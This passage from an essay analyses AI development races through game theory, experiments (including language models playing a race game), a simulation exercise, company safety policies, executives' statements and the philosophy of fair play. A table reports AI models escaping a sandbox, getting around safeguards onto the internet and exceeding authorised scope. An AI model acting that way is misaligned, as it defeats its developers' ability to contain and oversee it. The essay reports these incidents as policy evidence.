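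A second prediction also failed, as participants who had chosen riskier gambles before the race, from six of increasing risk, did not play less safely. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and in one of their models the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This would be expected if people race mainly because others do, but it could also happen if some pairs were less careful than others, even if neither player was reacting to the other. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong for players whose own last choice had been safe, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

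The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After playing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead tended to play unsafe more often.

The risk in this experiment is also private. A player who falls behind is safe from any setback, however recklessly the winner has played, whereas the catastrophes in most of the models above hit everyone. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings and the two players' risks were independent, P at a maximum risk of 60 percent would fall from 27.2 to 10.9 and S from 5.4 to 2.2. The threshold would fall from 68 percent to 46, because a second unsafe player would add to the danger for both. It is unclear whether people would respond to this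 change, since they did not respond to a larger one.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reran this race with language models. They recorded 60 sequences of play in the two-player game for each of seven models and compared them with the 340 human sequences. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google Gemini models.

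Only GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent. At every risk level, some people nearly always played safe, some almost never did, and the rest were spread in between. Most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. The human players showed all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

Claude Opus 5 also matched its play to the payoffs better than any other model. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, where both players do better by racing, and almost never when it was 90 percent. Under the same rules and payoffs, GPT-5-nano played safe about 85 percent of the time or more at all three risk levels, even where this lowered its payoff.

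The 340 people varied more than the models partly because of the experiment's design, since sixty games by one model are more like sixty games by one person than like games by sixty people. The models also played against copies of themselves, so the experiment is a poor test of distrust between companies with different aims.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. In other tests, telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues call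 their findings exploratory, and choices that depend so heavily on one line of instructions are weak evidence of how a model would play if a real company used it to plan strategy.

### Forty-three simulated AI races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise that gives players more options than a choice between safe and unsafe. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Each turn, they decide how to use their research capacity and take policy actions they devise themselves, some in secret. They can negotiate, spy, form alliances or go to war. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

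*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on risks from AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks and, in four cases, AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

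When all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" formed, although the paper gives no count. Players in the role of companies told governments how important safety was and then often neglected it. In almost every game, facilitators asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay for safety, and no team ever did. Teams that were behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it.

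Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Cooperation generally required governments to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them. The best outcomes came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and signed treaties with strict verification. In some games, players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, which often helped.

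Either greed or fear could explain these defections, so we can't tell from them which game the teams were in. To tell the two motives apart, the facilitators would have had to ask each team what it believed about the others, or show each team that the others had complied and then offer it the choice again.

The exercise is even weaker evidence about the payoffs of real companies, because its designers chose the conditions for winning. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so racing was the expected result. To impress players, they made technical progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. The three facilitators had helped design the game and later wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues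 acknowledge most of these problems. The exercise is more useful for finding possibilities that a payoff table omits, such as the theft of a rival's models or a change of president that undoes an agreement.

### From the laboratory to a few large companies

Experimenters set the payoffs, so their results can show how people play an assurance game but not whether AI companies are in one. The results, including the success of promises in stag hunts, apply to companies only if the companies prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

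Some of these results may be encouraging for the AI race. There are only a few frontier developers, and they face the same rivals for years, so they resemble the fixed pairs in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments more than the groups of 15. But there are more than two of them, and if one company's racing could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a developer with more rivals needs more confidence in each one. Companies can also talk as often as they like, and in the laboratory two-way talk helped more than one-way messages.

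Other differences make restraint harder for developers than for players in these experiments. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the players in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments were uncertain only about each other's choices. Developers are also unsure how large the prize and the danger are, and what their rivals want. In the race experiment, each player saw after every round what the other had done and how much risk the other had accumulated, whereas a developer may not learn for months that a rival has cut back on safety testing.

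The percentages should not be applied to AI companies. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, most of them for about twenty minutes, whereas a company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and investors with billions at stake. These people have time to calculate and can hire experts, so they may respond to a change in risk that the participants ignored. A chief executive may also have more to lose personally from slowing down than the participants did, if investors can replace one who lets a rival get ahead.

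## What do developers' words and actions show about the game they are in?

Experiments cannot reveal the payoffs of real companies, so the evidence has to come from what developers have written, said and done. Much of it fits both games, because they usually predict the same behavior. In either game, a company will race if it knows its rivals are racing, and may race if it is unsure. The predictions differ only when a company is sure that its rivals are holding back. It would then still race in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back in an assurance game.

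Chicken and dominant restraint also matter here, because both predict restraint by a company whose rivals are racing.

| Rivals, as the company sees them | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken | Dominant restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly racing | races | races | restrains itself | restrains itself |
| Hard to read | races | depends on its confidence | depends on its confidence | restrains itself |
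| Certainly holding back | races | restrains itself | races | restrains itself |

A company in a deadlock acts like one in a prisoner's dilemma, except that it would refuse even an enforceable agreement to slow down.

A company's promise of restraint is weak evidence of which game it is in, because almost any company gains if its rivals slow down and so has a reason to make that promise whatever it plans. Aumann made this argument about players in general. Written safety policies deserve somewhat more weight than speeches, because they set conditions in advance and outsiders can later compare them with what the company did.

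### The conditions in company policies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but the pledge promised restraint whatever rivals did.

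Anthropic dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

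In the terms of the two-player games, Anthropic is claiming that S is below P for the public as well as for its shareholders. That explains why it would not want to stop alone, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would stop if the others did, which is the question that separates the models. An appendix on competitors comes closer to answering that question.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
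|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Rivals are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as long as that takes |
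| A rival has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A company in an assurance game would make the promise that Anthropic makes for the case where its rivals are careful. The condition is hard to meet, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, much as one person who doesn't save releases all of Sen's savers. The competitors need not be American, so a Chinese company close enough to building such a model would count too.

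Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead bears on greed, since a company with no close rival has nobody to fear. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would use such a lead to win outright, whereas Anthropic says it would give up some of the lead to improve safety. The leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly slows down while its rival catches up. But Anthropic's promise lapses once its lead is no longer significant, so it commits the company to give up some of its margin but doesn't require it to share first place. A company would adopt a better safeguard at similar cost in almost any of the games.

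The promise to match a better safeguard has no capability threshold, but both promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models. The term roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has led to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count as such a doubling, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding appears to compare progress with and without such help, so it would not trigger the promises to delay on its own.

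Anthropic also decides for itself whether a condition is met, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know. If the evidence about rivals never became strong, it could keep racing indefinitely without violating the policy. The policy therefore fits an assurance game well, but a developer that intended to free-ride could also have adopted it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had a clause about rivals in its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to do the following:

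- confirm that the risk landscape has really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

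OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix both make restraint depend on how rivals behave. OpenAI keeps its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival is reckless, while Anthropic's strongest promises take effect only when it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. The difference matters most when developers can't tell what the others are doing, because OpenAI's requirements would still apply but Anthropic's strongest promises wouldn't.

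What the condition about overall risk allows also depends on whether an additional racer adds risk, and the formal models differ on this. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a single racer already causes all the harm, so a second adds no risk and OpenAI could lower its requirements. If each additional racer makes a disaster more likely, the condition should stop OpenAI from lowering them, but the company again decides for itself whether the condition is met.

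### What the chief executives said

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which takes its slogan from an open letter published that July, sets out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and left the other two to joint action.

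In the essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, mutual restraint (R) is worth more than it was in 2023. He adds that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that restraint without coordination would sacrifice it. A company in an assurance game would argue this way, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma until the agreement came into force, because it too would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

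Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

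According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave every company free to race internally. It would also lengthen the lag between building a system and releasing it, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a long enough lag turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

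Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company already has enough reason to delay a dangerous model, whatever its rivals do, then restraint is the dominant strategy where it is needed, and no company needs assurance that the others will hold back. But a company that was behind and wanted to catch up would also have reason to say that a slowdown wasn't necessary.

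Governments were less receptive. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's side dismissed the call for one as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's remark is the decisive-prize argument, and anyone who believes it will consider T very high.

Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the current order would benefit the leader, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want one. The offer may still have been sincere, since a company can prefer mutual restraint because it is ahead. But that preference may not outlast the lead, and companies further behind have less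 reason to share it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a moderate lead can prevent a pause for this reason.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. These are complaints about missing assurance, although cautious developers are also at a disadvantage in a prisoner's dilemma.

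Both companies have also made promises that do not mention rivals. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would give up superintelligence rather than let people lose control of the future by building it, and that it thinks every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Taken literally, these are promises of dominant restraint, which means holding back whatever their rivals do, beyond a certain level of danger. Each company would decide when it had reached that level, probably under pressure from competitors that had not stopped.

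Amodei's second essay also shows that a developer's game can depend on how much restraint is proposed. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone paused. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he wouldn't. If that is right, Amodei may prefer joint pacing to a race, as in an assurance game, but prefer a race to a complete stop by everyone, as in a deadlock. A company with these preferences can sincerely say "we would slow down if they did" and still be unwilling to stop even if its rivals stopped too.

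### Who held back, and why

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also did things that cost them time.

| When | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused frontier training | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model had got around safeguards and onto the internet |
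| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed pretraining of its next model to January | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind the decision |

Heath (2026) reported the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, during which OpenAI moved resources to safety. OpenAI says that the pause in one kind of training lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run resumed on August 28. Lotz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's September pause with Anthropic's delay, which Amodei called proactive, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Reuters reported the shelved release on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal.

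These acts of restraint seem to fit neither model, because in both a company that expects its rivals to race should race too. Google, for one, kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Either the companies that held back gave up little by doing so, or they had reasons that did not depend on their rivals.

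OpenAI had such reasons each time. A model that breaks out of its test environment can expose its developer to lawsuits, stricter regulation and the loss of customers, so repairing the fault may be profitable even during a race. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) mentions that the White House already had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that may well be true. The pause shows that the company thought continuing would hurt it more, but not what it would do if it had a reliable model and a rival had paused.

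Anthropic's delay is more informative, because Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei didn't present any of this as required by the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause therefore did not mean that it would use every opportunity to race.

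However, it is hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider ever saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. On the morning of the announcement, the share price rose by about 7 percent. An index was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the six-week delay, but they evidently did not treat it as a disaster.

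Tech Trenches does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of October 26, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company trying to win the race would also have good reason to stop others from stealing its work.

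Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up a commercial advantage without any assurance that its rivals would do the same, which is hard to explain by greed and fear alone. But the estimate is the company's own, and nobody can observe how large the lead would have been otherwise.

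If a company paused to its own disadvantage while its rivals kept racing, that would count against both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, at least for a pause of that length. It would not settle whether the game was chicken, in which the company would speed up again if the others stopped, or dominant restraint, in which it would hold back whatever the others did.

### Asking for a law

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter waiting period than it would accept if every developer had to wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary wait hopelessly short. He assumes, for the sake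 of argument, that it would take six more generations of models to reach dangerous capability levels, in which case the waits would add up to at most 84 days.

A company can do less on its own than it asks every company to do without being a hypocrite. In Sen's isolation paradox, a form of prisoner's dilemma, a man would vote for a law that made everyone save but would save nothing without it. A company in an assurance game would behave similarly if it doubted that its rivals would hold back. We therefore can't tell from a company's support for binding rules which of these two games it is in, though that support is evidence against deadlock, in which a company prefers the race to mutual restraint.

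A company's call for rules counts for less as evidence if the rules would favour that company. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI start-up, who argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let incumbents shut out new competitors. That objection is stronger against licences and audits than against a waiting period for frontier models, because a waiting period would slow the incumbents themselves.

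### Were the pledges kept?

Outsiders can check the promise about embedded evaluators better than any of the others. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR published findings the next month, and Amodei says the evaluators have begun work. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of employees, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

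This shortfall matters because real access would be better evidence than any statement. Every company wants its rivals to believe in its restraint, but an evaluator who sees the training schedule could catch one that plans to break its word. Real access is therefore riskier for a free-rider than for an honest company. Partial access is weaker evidence, since an honest company protecting trade secrets and a company hiding a training run would both restrict what evaluators can see.

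Agreed limits on the pace of development have made less progress. Siegler wrote in August that there were no formal agreements to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in the autumn that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and stressed how hard it would be to get all frontier developers to agree on one. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. On November 30, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with an essay proposing common thresholds.

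OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but this is weak evidence that the two companies had begun to reciprocate. Amodei gave a reason other than reciprocity for Anthropic's delay. OpenAI paused after a security failure, so we can infer little from its pause about whether it would hold back by choice. Neither company could be sure that the other was restraining itself, or for how long.

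### A test that could separate the models

To learn which game a developer is in, one would have to watch what it does once it is sure its rivals are holding back. Suppose the frontier developers agree to delay their next large training runs by three months, and evaluators inside each company confirm to the others that its computers are not being used for the delayed run. Each company now knows it could gain three months on its rivals by starting anyway. A company in a prisoner's dilemma will look for a way to do this, such as running the training under another name or moving it to a partner's data centre. A company in an assurance game will keep to the delay even if it finds a way around the evaluators.

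A company that raced while sure that the others would keep the agreement would show greed, whatever it had said before. Keeping the agreement would be weaker evidence of a company's motives, because it might only fear retaliation, which can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. To rule that out, evaluators would have to look at work that rivals could not see, or at the last weeks before the agreement ended, when retaliation would come too late to matter. The agreement would also have to be voluntary, because a heavy fine can make any company behave as if it preferred restraint.

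Until such an agreement exists, developers could make their conditional promises easier to test. Anthropic could say what would count as "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, and OpenAI could say how it would confirm that a rival had released a dangerous system. A company that wants mutual restraint gains from setting a standard its rivals can meet, whereas a free-rider has reason to keep the standard so vague that nobody ever meets it.

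## What does fairness require of a developer in each game?

Knowing which game a developer is in lets us work out what it will do if it follows its own interests, but not what it ought to do. A company that could gain by secretly starting a training run may still owe it to its rivals to wait, while a company whose rivals are already racing may owe them nothing. Philosophers discuss such cases under the principle of fairness, or fair play, which holds that those who accept the benefits of a just cooperative scheme must do their share in it.

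### The principle and its conditions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in 1955, in a passage that Simmons (1979) quotes at length in *The Principle of Fair Play*. Hart says that when people run a joint enterprise by rules and so give up some of their liberty, those who have submitted to the rules "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Officials may enforce the rules, but those who have benefited owe their obedience to the other members.

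Rawls later adopted the principle and added conditions. In his version, a person must do his part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Rawls writes that we should not "gain from the cooperative labors of others without doing our fair share".

Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, gives the example of a railway where passengers are supposed to buy a ticket from a machine, but nothing stops them from boarding without one. Someone who boards without paying enjoys a service that other passengers keep going by following the rule, and so wrongs those passengers. Tosi finds five conditions in the principle:

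- The scheme has rules, which people recognise and treat as requirements.
- The scheme is reasonably just, and it distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.
- The person has accepted the benefits.
- The benefits are real and worth what the rules cost him.
- The participants give something up for the scheme, or at least restrict their liberty.

An agreement among the frontier developers to delay their next large training runs by three months could meet all five conditions. Much of what companies have done meets fewer. Without the condition about rules, almost everyone would owe something to almost everyone else. Tosi quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that someone who stops to enjoy a street musician's playing and gives nothing may be selfish but violates no obligation. Similarly, a developer that gains ground while a rival repairs its own security owes that rival nothing.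 OpenAI paused in 2026 for its own reasons and under no shared rule, so fairness did not require anything of its rivals in return. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, which came closer to a shared rule.

The acceptance condition is harder to meet. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. The man has benefited, but he hasn't accepted the benefit. For Simmons, accepting a benefit means wanting it when it comes, making some effort to get it, or at least not trying to avoid it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, most of what a state provides is "open" goods such as defence, which people can hardly avoid and therefore can't be said to accept. Rivals' restraint is also an open good, since it makes a developer safer whether or not the developer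 wanted its rivals to slow down.

This is a small problem for some developers. Tosi treats acceptance as an attitude. A person accepts an open good if he welcomes it, knows the rules that produce it and benefits enough to outweigh the burdens those rules place on him. A chief executive who publicly asks the whole industry to slow down has made his attitude clear. A company that says it never wanted a slowdown is harder to hold to a duty of fairness. Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, would drop the requirement of acceptance for benefits, such as public order, that everyone needs and that only general cooperation can provide. If preventing an AI catastrophe is such a benefit, even an unwilling developer must share the burden. But Klosko was writing about citizens and states, and hardly anyone disputes the need for public order, whereas developers do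 dispute the need for a slowdown.

Rawls also requires the scheme to be just, because he thinks consent to a clearly unjust arrangement binds no more than a promise made under threat. Simmons objects that a threat voids a promise by making it involuntary, but people can join an unjust scheme freely, and even members of a criminal conspiracy seem to owe one another something. Tosi replies that promises raise the same puzzle. If someone pays a hitman who then refuses to kill, either the hitman never had an obligation to kill or his duty not to murder easily outweighs it.

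An agreement between developers can be good for them but bad for everyone else. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing ahead than by pacing together. On either of Tosi's readings, a company that refused to let its rival take a turn would do nothing wrong on balance, because taking turns endangers outsiders for the companies' profit.

### A duty that rests on no benefit

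A developer that stays out of every agreement may avoid obligations under the principle of fairness, but it would still have some duties under Rawls's natural duty of justice. This duty requires people to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when they can do so without much sacrifice.

An obligation of fairness comes from something a person has done voluntarily, such as accepting a benefit, and he owes it to the other participants. The natural duty of justice binds people whatever they have done, and they owe it to everyone. Rawls also counts not harming others and helping people in need as natural duties, so a person cannot excuse cruelty by saying that he never promised not to be cruel.

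Assurance is one of Rawls's reasons for making the duty bind everyone. He argues that making it depend on accepting benefits would "complicate the assurance problem". Citizens would have to judge whether others had accepted the benefits voluntarily, which is hard to define for people who were born into a political system. They would be less confident that everyone else was bound, and the state might have to rely more on force.

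The same difficulty would arise among AI companies. Suppose four developers agree to pause and a fifth stays out. If the fifth is bound only by limits it accepts, the other four must guess whether it thinks it has accepted any, and they grow more afraid of being overtaken. If everyone agrees that a just limit binds every developer, whether or not it has accepted it, the four no longer have to guess about that. But this assures them only if they also expect the fifth to comply, since it could recognize its duty and still ignore it.

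A developer's duty also depends on whether the limit is a law or a voluntary pact. Rawls distinguishes institutions that inevitably apply to people, such as a constitution and the basic laws of property, from associations and activities that they choose to join. If a legislature passed a just law limiting training runs, the natural duty would bind every developer under that law, including those that had lobbied against it. A voluntary pact among companies is more like an association, so it would bind mainly its members, and mainly through the principle of fairness. The fifth developer would still have the duty to help establish a just arrangement if it could do so without much sacrifice.

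However, Klosko argues that a natural duty that requires only small sacrifices is too weak to support a state, because states demand taxes, obedience and sometimes military service at the risk of death. Without that limit, the duty would be strong enough, but it would no longer be obvious why people should accept it. He argues instead that people owe large sacrifices to others who make similar sacrifices to produce benefits that all of them need. If he is right, a developer can't owe humanity in general a pause that requires a large sacrifice merely because the pause would do some good, but it can owe one to rivals who are making the same sacrifice. It is therefore important for the developer to know what its rivals are doing.

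### Rivals who keep the agreement

Suppose that A and B have agreed to restrain themselves, and A knows that B is keeping the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), A would gain one point (T − R) by racing, and B would fall from 3 to 0. This is free-riding, which the principle of fairness forbids. A cannot defend racing on the ground that it is only following its interests, because the principle exists for cases in which interest and fairness conflict.

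A developer that races alone takes away most of what its rival hoped to gain from the agreement. This makes racing worse than ordinary free-riding, such as travelling without a ticket, which leaves the railway running. Some philosophers hold that shirking is unfair only if it denies someone else a benefit, and racing in the prisoner's dilemma is unfair even on this narrow view.

But the narrow view would excuse small violations, and Simmons argues that it is mistaken. He describes a community that protects its water pressure by banning lawn watering in the evening, although the pressure would hold up even if half the members watered. A member who breaks the rule deprives nobody of water, but he still acts unfairly because he takes advantage of neighbours who follow it in good faith. A developer that starts its training run a week before the agreed date takes advantage of its rivals in the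 same way, even though the early start adds no measurable danger.

In the assurance game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), if A is sure that B will comply, A expects 4 from complying and only 3 from racing. Compliance then requires no sacrifice from A, and little that A would want to do is unfair. A could still wrong B by racing, which would reduce B's payoff from 4 to 0, but A would do so only by mistake or if its preferences changed.

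It is doubtful whether A even has a debt of fairness to repay. Tosi argues that if the participants in a scheme give up nothing, a person who takes the benefits without giving anything back may be ungrateful but isn't unfair. If B is sure that A will restrain itself, B gives up nothing for A's sake, because B too gets 4 by restraining itself and 3 by racing. An agreement between two such companies is like one about which side of the road to drive on, which everyone has reason to keep even without a sense of fairness.

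B does make a sacrifice if it restrains itself before it can be sure of A, even if A then complies and B gets its 4 points. If B holds back when it is only 80 percent confident in A, it accepts a 20 percent chance of getting 0 instead of 2. So in an assurance game, the developer that goes first has a claim on the others that those who follow in complete safety don't have.

Some companies may also lose more than others by complying. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can have the payoffs of an assurance game while a laggard has those of a prisoner's dilemma. If an agreement froze their positions, the laggard would lose its chance to catch up, while the leader would lose nothing. Simmons suggests that people who get only a small share of a scheme's benefits owe only a small share of its burdens. On that view, the laggard could fairly ask for a shorter delay than the leader's, or for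 some of the leader's gains in return for accepting an equal delay.

But not every inequality excuses a laggard for breaking the terms. Tosi compares fair play to a basketball game between schools from a rich and a poor district. The players can play fairly even though the inequality between the districts is unfair, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller basket. A laggard may therefore complain about terms that favour the leader, but the principle of fair play gives it no right to break fair terms just because the leader has more money or chips.

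### Rivals who race

If B races, fairness to B doesn't require A to hold back in either game, because B has given nothing up and A has received no benefit from any restraint by B. Holding back would also lower A's payoff from 2 to 0. It would mainly benefit B, whose payoff would rise from 2 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 3 in the assurance game.

Fairness requires a developer to restrain itself only when it has sufficient assurance that others will do their part. The duty lapses only while that assurance is missing. If B stops racing and A has good evidence of this, A can't use what B did last year as a reason to keep racing.

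With more than two developers, some may comply while others race. Suppose five companies agree to a delay and one starts racing. The other four still owe one another restraint as long as it does some good, for example by keeping the risk lower than it would be with five racers. Simmons's water scheme supports this, since a member who sees one neighbour watering his lawn is not entitled to do the same while the others are still going without. If a single racer removes all the benefit of restraint, as in some of the formal models, the four may reasonably give up. Even then, a company that starts racing without telling the other three exploits them until they find out.

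### Rivals nobody can read

A developer usually won't know whether its rivals are complying, and one that races may use this uncertainty as an excuse. The strength of that excuse depends on the game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, doubt about whether rivals will hold back is a poor excuse for racing. A developer that follows its payoffs would race even if it were certain that its rivals were holding back, so the doubt doesn't affect its choice. If the rivals were racing too, the developer has wronged nobody by the standard of fairness, but only by luck. If they held back, it has exploited them.

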